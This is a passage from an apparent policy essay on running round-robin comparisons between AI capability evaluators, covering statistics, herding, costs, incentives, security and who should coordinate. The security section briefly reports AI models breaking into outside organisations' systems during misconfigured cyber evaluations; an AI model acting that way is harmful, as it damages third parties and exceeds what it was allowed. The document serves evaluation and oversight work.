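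If a model attempts each question ten times, the coordinator should average the ten scores for each question and then calculate the standard error across questions, because attempts at the same question are not independent. The standard error should also allow for related questions. SQuAD 2.0 has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, another reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error three times as large. If the pilot's uncertainties for SQuAD 2.0 were also too small by a factor of three, E for the 9.4-point gap between the US and the UK would fall from 9.4 to 3.1, which is still far above 1.

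Errors of this kind are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Messing, which found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If u(x) and u(X) are both half their proper size, E is twice as large as it should be, and an accurate evaluator may appear to have failed. The coordinator should therefore calculate all the uncertainties from the participants' logs in the same way, and publish them alongside the participants' own estimates.

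*A Calibrated Instrument* also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A coordinator could run a similar test by splitting its own reference runs into two halves many times, each time treating one half as a participant's results. If the absolute value of E exceeds 1 in much more than 5% of the splits, the uncertainties are too small.

Some agent exercises may have too few tasks for any of these calculations. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

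### Why few participants limit the result

Extra attempts make each deviation more precise but do little to improve the estimate of the spread between evaluators, because each evaluator contributes only one offset. With p evaluators, the relative error of the estimated spread is roughly 1/√(2(p − 1)). The last column below is for an estimated spread of 6 points, assuming normally distributed offsets and negligible run-to-run noise.

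| Evaluators | Relative error | 95% interval for the true spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 3 to 38 points |
| 5 | 35% | 4 to 17 points |
| 8 | 27% | 4 to 12 points |
| 10 | 24% | 4 to 11 points |

A result from three evaluators rules out almost nothing. Increasing the number from three to five removes more than half of the upper range, but increasing it from eight to ten changes little. This supports Horwitz's minimum of five participants and the eight in IUPAC's guidelines.

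Further rounds can help, but how much depends on what causes the offsets. Suppose the same five evaluators take part in three rounds. If each evaluator's offset is new every round, for example because the evaluator rebuilds its scaffold for each model, the rounds provide 12 independent comparisons instead of 4, and the relative error falls from 35% to 20%. If each evaluator has the same offset every round, the coordinator learns those five offsets very well but almost nothing more about how a sixth evaluator would differ.

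Testing several models in one round shows whether an evaluator's deviation is general or specific to one model. If an evaluator's deviations vary between models with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each deviation has a standard error of 1 point, the uncertainty of the evaluator's general offset is 4.1 points with one model and 2.1 points with four. More attempts on a single model would barely reduce the 4.1 points, because they reduce only the standard error and not the variation between models.

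After a first round, the coordinator can estimate how much of the variation comes from evaluators, models and runs, then calculate which of the three to add more of in the next round. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses this approach, called a decision study, to work out how many language models and prompting strategies to average over for a stable estimate.

The coordinator should publish each evaluator's deviation in every round as well as the average. An evaluator with deviations of −8, −7 and −9 has a steady error that readers can allow for. If the deviations are −8, +7 and +1, they average zero, but the evaluator could still be far off in the next round.

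### Pooling the data with a hierarchical model

The July 2025 cyber strand involved several institutes, two models, two benchmarks and many settings, and simple averages handle such data badly. The institutes analysed the results with HiBayES, a framework from the UK institute. HiBayES combines results from related groups, such as tasks in the same benchmark, through "partial pooling" (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Each group gets its own estimate, but the estimates for groups with little data also draw on results from the others.

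Seah and colleagues tried several statistical models and chose the one that fitted best. It grouped the tasks by benchmark and partially pooled the effects of the two AI models. A round robin would add a term for each evaluator's offset, which this analysis lacked. A simple version for one AI model is:

k<sub>it</sub> ~ Binomial(n<sub>it</sub>, p<sub>it</sub>)

log(p<sub>it</sub> / (1 − p<sub>it</sub>)) = β + T<sub>t</sub> + L<sub>i</sub>

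L<sub>i</sub> ~ Normal(0, σ<sub>L</sub>)

Evaluator i makes n<sub>it</sub> attempts at task t, each with probability p<sub>it</sub> of success, and succeeds k<sub>it</sub> times. β is the general level of success, T<sub>t</sub> is how easy the task is, and L<sub>i</sub> is the evaluator's offset. In the last line, the offsets come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ<sub>L</sub>, the between-evaluator spread. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* provides a precedent for such a term. It describes a framework for estimating the reliability of automated graders while also answering the main research question.

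The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of success, so L<sub>i</sub> is no longer in percentage points. An offset of −0.5 lowers a 50% chance of success to 38%, but a 90% chance only to 85%. A log-odds offset is often more realistic than a fixed number of points, because a weak scaffold cannot lower the success rate by many points on tasks that the model solves in nearly every attempt. The coordinator should convert the offsets back into points before publishing them.

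Partial pooling moves uncertain estimates towards the average. In the simplest case, the coordinator multiplies the measured deviation by σ<sub>L</sub>² / (σ<sub>L</sub>² + u²), where σ<sub>L</sub> is the spread between evaluators and u is the deviation's uncertainty. Suppose σ<sub>L</sub> is 6 points and two evaluators are both 12 points low. If the first has an uncertainty of 1 point, its pooled deviation is −11.7. If the second completed only a few tasks and has an uncertainty of 6 points, its pooled deviation is −6. This is a sensible estimate of how far off the second evaluator usually is, but publishing only that figure would be unfair. Doing less work would make a bad result look better, so the measured deviation should be the official one.

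#### The effect of prior assumptions

A Bayesian analysis begins with prior assumptions about plausible values, and with five evaluators the prior for σ<sub>L</sub> matters a great deal. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior for the spread between two test domains that puts 95% of the probability below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. A coordinator that used the same prior for evaluators would be assuming, before seeing any results, that the spread is almost certainly below 5 points for a score near 50%. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating priors openly lets others criticise them. A coordinator could go further and publish the spread under several priors.

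Their rule for equivalence would not suit a round robin either. They treat two AI models as equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies inside the wider one. Under this rule, an evaluator with very little data could appear equivalent to everyone because its interval is so wide. It is better to set a tolerance in advance, such as 4 points, and call two evaluators equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that tolerance. *A Calibrated Instrument* also fixes its equivalence limits in advance.

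HiBayES cannot make up for too few participants or too little data. Seah and colleagues report that their intervals remained wide despite ten attempts per task. According to UK AISI's documentation, *HiBayES*, the software takes logs from Inspect as input, so participants who use another program, as Singapore did for the fraud tests, would have to convert their logs. For a first round, the deviations and question-by-question comparisons should come first, with the hierarchical model as an additional analysis.

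### What to publish

The report should begin with the name of the model, the reference value and its uncertainty, the acceptable spread s, and the estimated between-evaluator spread with its interval. A table with the rows below should follow, with one column for each evaluator. The example shows evaluator D, whose scoring program was faulty, from the invented exercise with a fixed protocol and free methods. The reference value for D's method is 62%, with an uncertainty of 0.8 points, and s is 4 points.

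| Row | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First result | The score submitted before the coordinator disclosed the reference value | 53% |
| Corrected result | Any later score, clearly marked as a correction | 62% |
| Uncertainty | The standard uncertainty, with the number of tasks and attempts behind it | 1 point from run-to-run noise; 200 tasks, ten attempts each |
| Access | Type of connection, filters, visible reasoning and days of access | Developer's API, cyber filters off, reasoning hidden, 15 working days |
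| Method | Scaffold, token budget and scoring rules | Own scaffold, 5 million tokens per attempt, exploits count as failures |
| Effort | Staff time and computing used, including tuning | 20 staff-days, 6 billion tokens |
| Deviation | D, E and z, based on the first result | −9 points, E = −3.5, z = −2.3 |
| Explanation | The cause, and whether the coordinator could confirm it | Scoring program rejected correct answers; confirmed by rescoring |

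The uncertainty in the third row covers only run-to-run noise, which is enough to decide whether two evaluators differ on these 200 tasks. To predict the deviation on other tasks, the coordinator also has to account for how much the deviation varies from task to task, as Miller's formula does.

The rows on access and effort help readers interpret a shortfall. An evaluator that was 9 points low after four days might do much better with four weeks, but if it had already spent four weeks, its method is probably weak. The coordinator should still not adjust the deviation for effort, because people who rely on the evaluator's next assessment will get only what it can do in the time it has.

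If the reference value is a lower bound, the deviation row should read "at least 9 points low", and a value of E between −1 and 1 shows only that the evaluator matched the best known method. The formula for u(D) assumes that x and X are independent, which is not the case if a participant's own result contributed to the reference value. That participant's deviation will tend to be too small, and the table should mark it.

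A ranking would add little, because evaluators with deviations of −3 and −4 may swap places in the next exercise. Readers would also give the order more weight than the uncertainties justify.

### How a regulator could use the figures

An evaluator's report on a new model normally gives only the uncertainty from its own runs. A regulator can add the between-evaluator spread:

total uncertainty = √(u(x)² + σ<sub>L</sub>²)

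Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards if a model solves more than 25% of a set of tasks, the threshold that Luettgau and colleagues use as an illustration. An evaluator reports 22%, with a standard error of 1 point. Based on that standard error alone, the chance that the true rate is above 25% seems to be about 0.1%. If the between-evaluator spread is 6 points at this level, the total uncertainty is 6.1 points and the chance rises to about 31%. The regulator might then ask for a second assessment or require the safeguards anyway.

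If the regulator knows how the evaluator did in earlier rounds, it can use that record instead of the general spread. If the evaluator's results averaged 4 points low across four models, with the same variation between models as in the earlier example, the best estimate for the new model is 26%. Its uncertainty is √(1² + 2.1² + 4²), or 4.6 points, which combines the uncertainty in the run itself (1 point), the uncertainty in the average deviation (2.1 points) and the variation between models (4 points). The chance that the true rate is above the threshold rises to about 59%.

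Both calculations assume that the evaluator's methods have not changed much and that evaluators share no error. Evaluators probably do share an error when they try to find the most a model can do, and in that case the regulator should treat the calculated chance as a minimum. The regulator should also repeat the calculation with the upper end of the interval for σ<sub>L</sub>, which is 17 points in the example with five evaluators. If this changes the decision, the exercise has not measured the spread well enough to settle the decision.

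### Would published deviations make evaluators herd?

An evaluator that expects the coordinator to publish its deviation has a reason to avoid unusual results. It might deliberately move its answer towards what it thinks the others will report. Probably more often, it would do so without dishonesty, by searching for bugs when its first score is surprisingly low and stopping once the score looks normal. It would not keep searching after a first score that matched its expectations, even though there may be just as many bugs.

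Herding, like collusion, makes the between-evaluator spread look too small. If every evaluator moved halfway towards the same expected answer, a spread of 6 points would shrink to 3. The average would shift too. If the evaluators' honest results averaged 66%, but everyone expected 50% because the developer had published that score, the reported average would be 58%.

Thompson and colleagues describe a related problem in chemistry. Laboratories use their scores to impress customers and accreditation assessors, so analysts feel pressure to excel in the test instead of using it to check their routine work. Thompson and colleagues think organisers mostly cannot detect or prevent this.

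An independent reference value removes part of the incentive, because an evaluator gains nothing by matching the others if they are wrong. But an evaluator with a noisy result and a good guess about the reference value can still expect a smaller deviation if it reports a value between the two. The coordinator should therefore accept only scores that it can reproduce from the logs. It should also ask for the logs of every run on the test tasks, including abandoned ones, to check whether an evaluator kept changing its set-up until it got the expected score.

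Herding is also less likely when evaluators don't know what result to expect. New tasks have no published scores, and only the coordinator knows about a planted property. The coordinator could test for herding by including some tasks that look like a well-known benchmark but are much harder. Results close to the benchmark's published score would be a sign that evaluators had reported what they expected.

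Unusually close agreement is another warning sign. Suppose eight evaluators each have a run-to-run standard error of 2 points. Even with identical methods, their results should have a standard deviation of about 2 points. A standard deviation of 0.5 points or less would occur by chance less than 1 time in 2,000. Differences between evaluators would widen the spread and hide moderate herding, so this test can catch only extreme cases.

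Evaluators may also come to agree because the exercise has improved their methods. If one evaluator learns from the shared logs that its token limit was too low and raises it, its next result will be closer to the others'. The next round can distinguish this from herding if it uses new tasks and an independent reference value. An evaluator with a better method will be closer to the reference value, while one that has only learned what the others tend to report will be closer to the others.

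It seems better to publish the deviations and make the scores hard to adjust. Keeping the deviations secret would reduce the pressure to conform, but evaluators already see developers' published scores and know when their own results look odd.

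## What it costs and why participants might refuse

The July 2025 cyber tests allow a cost estimate because the institutes published their settings. Each model attempted each of 119 tasks ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached the limit, one participant would need about 3 billion tokens to test one model.

Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input), and very little for input they have already stored in a cache. An agent's scaffold usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step, so most of an agent's tokens are cached input. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens of new input for GPT-6.2 Astra, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's everyday model, costs a quarter as much.

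| How the 3 billion tokens divide | Sol, one participant | Astra, one participant | Astra, eight participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output (the maximum) | $30,000 | $119,000 | $952,000 |
| All new input | $6,000 | $24,000 | $190,000 |
| 90% cached input, 5% new input, 5% output | $2,100 | $8,200 | $66,000 |

The split in the last row is an assumption, but it is much closer to how agents work than the other two. Very long conversations could cost more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists doubled input and cache rates for that earlier model when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

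The actual cost at these settings would probably be even lower, because many attempts end early. In 2025, one of the two models reached the limit in only 19% of its failures on the harder benchmark, and neither gained much from tokens beyond the first million. If a participant ran five attempts per task, which gave nearly the same precision as ten, and averaged 500,000 tokens per attempt, it would use a tenth of the maximum and pay about $800 for Astra.

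But newer models can use much larger token budgets. The larger of the two budgets that the UK institute compared was 100 million tokens per attempt. At that budget, and with the same mix of tokens, the full set of tasks would cost each participant about $330,000. Cutting the test to 40 tasks with five attempts at each would reduce that to $55,000. Question tests are far cheaper. Ten attempts at each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, with 10,000 tokens of output per attempt, would cost about $800.

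The number of attempts would not be unusual either. Eight participants would make 9,520 in total at the 2025 settings. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive security work, gave eleven models four attempts at each of 250 tasks, or 11,000 in total.

Any cost estimate in dollars will soon be out of date. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% about five weeks after announcing it. Prices can also rise, as when Google set the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December. Organisers should therefore set the budget in tokens and keep some money in reserve.

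An open model would probably cost less. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of one public price list, found that closed models had a median price 5.6 times that of open ones. But a server reserved for the exercise costs money even when idle, so prices per token are only a rough guide.

### Staff cost more than tokens

The next table adds the cost of the other work for two rounds on GPT-6.2 Astra, one with a fixed protocol and one with free choice of method. Both use the full token allowance from 2025 and the token mix from the last row of the table above. The staff times and the rate of $1,000 per day are assumptions.

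| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' model use | Eight participants, two parts each | $131,000 |
| Coordinator's model use | Twenty reference attempts per task, and ten to replay the best method | $25,000 |
| Participants' staff | 20 days each | $160,000 |
| Human review | One success per task and participant, 15 minutes each | $30,000 |
| Coordinator's staff | Two people for six months | $250,000 |
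| Total | | $596,000 |

Model use makes up about a quarter of the total cost. Tuning on practice tasks or adding a second model would increase that expense. Human review would cost more for tests such as the July 2025 fraud tasks, where people had to judge whether an agent had behaved safely. Hacking tasks usually have a definite answer that a program can check, so reviewers mainly look for cheating.

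The coordinator's work is easy to underestimate. In medical schemes, it includes enrolling participants, planning the round, analysing the results, writing individual reports and answering appeals. Buchta and colleagues note that the coordinator may outsource several of these steps, but not the statistical evaluation. Later rounds should cost less because the coordinator can reuse its software and contracts.

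For many evaluators, staff time will be a bigger obstacle than money. The head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. An evaluator taking part in a round robin at the time would have had to neglect either the exercise or the new models. The coordinator should allow several weeks for testing and let participants choose which days they work on it.

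### Developers

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so rival developers can cooperate. But they have several reasons to be careful, including the risk of exposing trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers might work out details of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

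Most of these risks come from deeper access than a round robin needs. Participants mainly send prompts and read answers, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. For tests with the safety filters off, they suggest precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and one staff member who handles all contact with evaluators. Using the same contract for all participants would also take less of the developer's time than negotiating eight separate ones.

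Competition law is a concern when rivals meet to discuss their products. Comparing results on a model already on sale should involve little sensitive information, but talks about release dates, prices or unreleased models could create legal problems. The coordinator should collect the results itself, keep those subjects off the agenda and have a competition lawyer check the exercise's rules beforehand.

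Developers' terms of use often forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. A rival developer that takes part will collect thousands of answers, so it needs written permission and should promise to use them only for the exercise. Adan and colleagues note that outside researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The contract should therefore state which tests the developer allows and protect participants who run only those tests.

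Some developers restrict access to cyber capabilities. OpenAI says that the safeguards on GPT-6.2 restrict some legitimate security testing, and Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. If verification took place after the round had begun, a developer could exclude a participant by refusing or delaying it, so the developer should approve all participants before anyone starts.

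#### Embarrassment and outdated results

The most awkward result for a developer would be a large error by its own team. Suppose the company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that solved at least half of a set of hacking tasks, then released a model without them because its team measured 45%. If the round robin later established a reference value of at least 60%, readers would ask whether the company should have released the model. Revealing such errors is one of the most useful things a round robin could do, so organisers cannot promise developers that none will be found, but they can offer time to fix a dangerous weakness before publication and a right to reply in the report.

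Developers may also object that the report will describe a model they have already replaced. An exercise with eight weeks of testing and eight weeks of analysis takes sixteen weeks, but GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra after less than eleven. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, cites OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

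But a superseded model can still be available, as long as the developer has promised not to retire it during the exercise. Anthropic, for example, says it will keep Claude Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027. The main results are also about the evaluators, whose methods change less often than the models. A developer may find it easier to take part with a model it no longer advertises as its best, since bad news about that model will do less commercial harm.

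### Independent evaluators

Small evaluators would need someone else to pay for at least the model use. The obvious option is free credits from the developer, but these would add to a dependence that already worries some evaluators. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, though it says it takes no other payment from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

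Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the conditions of independent evaluations, cannot deal with this pressure. He imagines an evaluator who fears losing a job offer and invitations to evaluate later models if he writes an unfavourable report. METR's disclosure makes the second fear plausible. In a round robin, the evaluator that elicits the strongest performance from a model might produce the best result and also annoy the developer most.

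The coordinator could reduce this dependence by paying for access from a common fund. Adan and colleagues treat grants as resources that an evaluator controls for the funded period, but count a provider's credits as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. Developers could still contribute to the fund, as long as they had no say in who received the money. The contract could also forbid a developer from ending an evaluator's existing access because of the evaluator's result. Nobody can force a developer to invite an evaluator back for the next model, but people could at least see if it dropped the evaluator with the smallest deviation.

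Evaluators may also fear losing customers, a risk that only participants take in a first round. At present an evaluator loses nothing by staying out, because nobody publishes deviations and customers cannot tell a careful evaluator from a careless one. This could change once a few evaluators have good records. Customers might then ask the others why they have none, which would give the best of them a reason to join.

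A good record in these exercises will bring an evaluator more business only if governments, or others who rely on evaluation results, help decide which evaluators developers use. A developer choosing alone may prefer an evaluator that reports low figures to one that reports accurate ones.

### Governments

Government institutes may be unable to share some tests, either because the tests contain classified information about weapons or because sharing would spoil them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale's head of policy said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the makers kept the data private. If the institute gave such questions to seven other evaluators,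 who all sent them through a developer's API, it could no longer be sure that the test was private.

A round robin can use new, unclassified tasks instead. An institute would then apply its ordinary tools to them and keep its secret tests out of the exercise. The result would be weaker evidence about its classified work, especially if that work uses different staff or software. The institute could run a second comparison with one or two allied governments, but outsiders would probably never learn the result.

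National interest can also deter a government from taking part. A poor result could weaken its institute's influence in international talks. If the model comes from one of the country's own companies, a high estimate of the model's dangers could hurt that company's sales abroad. A government may also prefer not to show how well it can draw out a model's hacking skill, since the same methods might help its own security services. Organisers can do little about the last concern except let participants share details of their scaffold only with the coordinator.

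The unequal roles in the Network's exercises suggest that institutes with less money need more than an invitation. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power, and note that exchange rates make this worse because providers charge in US dollars. Paying an institute's $8,200 model bill would help, but the institute also needs staff who can build and debug a scaffold. The coordinator could hold a training round first and pay for an engineer's time, though the institute should still run the tests itself.

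### Security when several sites test one model

Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The company paused external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them.

Every additional site is another place where somebody can make a serious configuration mistake. If each site independently had a 2% chance of one, eight sites would have about a 15% chance of at least one. More sites also mean more accounts with relaxed filters and more copies of sensitive logs.

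A single secure environment, run by the coordinator or a specialist host, would reduce the number of places to check. Participants could connect to it and bring their own scaffolds. But one hole in the environment would affect everybody's runs, so the participants' errors would no longer be independent. It would also be harder to learn how safely each evaluator works on its own premises, which a government relying on that evaluator may want to know.

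For a cyber exercise, it seems best to accept that limitation and use the single environment. Agents should be able to reach only the model and the practice targets. *CWE-bench* applied a strict version of this rule, running each attempt in an isolated container from which the agent could contact only its model's API. Someone who did not build the environment should check it before the first run, and every participant should know whom to call if an agent behaves unexpectedly.

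The organisers also need a rule for pausing the exercise. If one participant has a serious incident, all of them should pause until the coordinator knows whether the same fault could affect the others. They should also all pause if the developer suspends outside testing, as Anthropic did. Otherwise some evaluators might finish before the suspension while others return weeks later to a model with different filters. The schedule should leave enough time for such a pause.

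### Do laws or accreditation require comparisons?

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, comes closest to requiring a round robin. Accredited laboratories must compare their results with those of other laboratories where such comparisons are available and appropriate. An AI evaluator seeking accreditation would therefore have a reason to join an existing scheme. But the standard does not require anyone to set one up, or apply to evaluators that do not seek accreditation.

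NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required developers to use third-party evaluators or specified how extensive the evaluations should be. While developers don't have to get even one outside evaluation, there is little basis for requiring a comparison of several.

Lawmakers in California and Illinois have taken up audits of AI developers and the registration of auditors. An audit requirement alone would not lead to a round robin, because one auditor can satisfy it. A register would be more useful, because a state could list auditors for model testing only if they had taken part in a round robin within the past two years. This would resemble the OPCW's rule for designated laboratories, but at first the state should require only participation, not a good score, since nobody yet knows how much error is normal.

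The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models says that developers who sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term Charnock and colleagues criticise as too vague. Neither provision requires evaluators to compare their results. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission could appoint two or three teams to assess the same model separately and then compare their results. Two or three teams would be too few to estimate the between-evaluator spread well, but the comparison could reveal a large error before the Commission acted on it.

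In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company can keep this pledge by using a single evaluator that has never compared its results with anyone else's. The accord would be more useful for a round robin if companies also agreed to choose evaluators with a published record, which the pledge does not require.

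For now, the most practical incentive is demand from the people who use the results. A government that pays for evaluations can make participation a condition of its contracts without a new law. Developers can do the same when they hire outside evaluators, and so can philanthropic funders of non-profits. All three should cover the cost of participating and give evaluators time to prepare, or the condition will favour the largest organisations.

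### Who should coordinate

Participants have to trust the coordinator, because it will see everyone's results first and settle disputes. A useful test for conflicts of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The test comes from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

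| Candidate | Independence | Access to models | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Independent of developers, but its members would be participants | Has arranged joint tests, mostly on open models | Would depend on member governments |
| NIST | Independent of developers, but CAISSI is part of it | Already receives models for testing | US government |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Its members would be participants, and critics question their ties to AI companies | Members have worked with several developers | Would need a separate fund |
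| Standards body or testing-scheme provider | No evaluator of its own in the exercise | Would have to negotiate it | Fees or grants |

The International Network has the most experience with joint tests of AI models, and its membership makes it easier for governments to join. But its institutes would be setting the rules for a test they were also taking. This mattered less in the earlier exercises because nobody was judging the institutes.

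NIST started a programme in July 2026 that already has some of the parts a round-robin needs. According to MeriTalk, it tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, with common measures and scoring. Organisations can submit either a dataset or a model. The programme begins with models that handle images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It compares models, and neither of its two tracks compares evaluators. NIST could add a third track in which evaluators all tested the same model and NIST held the reference value. Other governments might still object to a US agency running the exercise, because most of the leading developers are based in the US. CAISI could hardly take part unless NIST kept it well apart from the coordinators.

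The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, could recruit independent evaluators quickly and knows the terms they work under. But its chair also heads governance at Transluce, an evaluation non-profit, and its members would make up a good part of the group being tested. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members are closely connected to AI companies through staff who have worked for both and through charities funded by billionaires who have invested in those companies. He says he is criticising this structure, not the intentions of individuals.

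These connections don't show that the Forum's members report biased results. A round robin could provide some evidence on whether they do, by comparing their deviations with those of government institutes and academics. With eight participants, though, only a large difference would be detectable. The Forum would be a poor choice to run that comparison, since it would be testing a criticism of its own members.

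Standards bodies usually write rules and let specialist providers run proficiency tests. Buchta and colleagues, many of whom work for such providers, stress the providers' neutrality. A provider would have experience with confidentiality, deadlines and appeals, but would have to hire people who understand AI agents. National measurement laboratories such as NPL could also run the exercise. They know how to establish reference values, but a laboratory whose own AI institute took part would face the same conflict as NIST.

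The coordinator should probably be a measurement laboratory or experienced provider, with the Network negotiating access and the Forum helping to recruit participants. The coordinator should control the reference value, the statistics and the final report, but can take technical advice from evaluators. Its staff should disclose job offers and past work for participants and developers, because Bak-Coleman finds that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

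Several funders should share the cost of the exercise, and none should be able to stop the report by withdrawing. Six governments and foundations contributing $100,000 each would cover the estimate above. They should pay in full before testing starts, so that none can influence the results by withholding an instalment.
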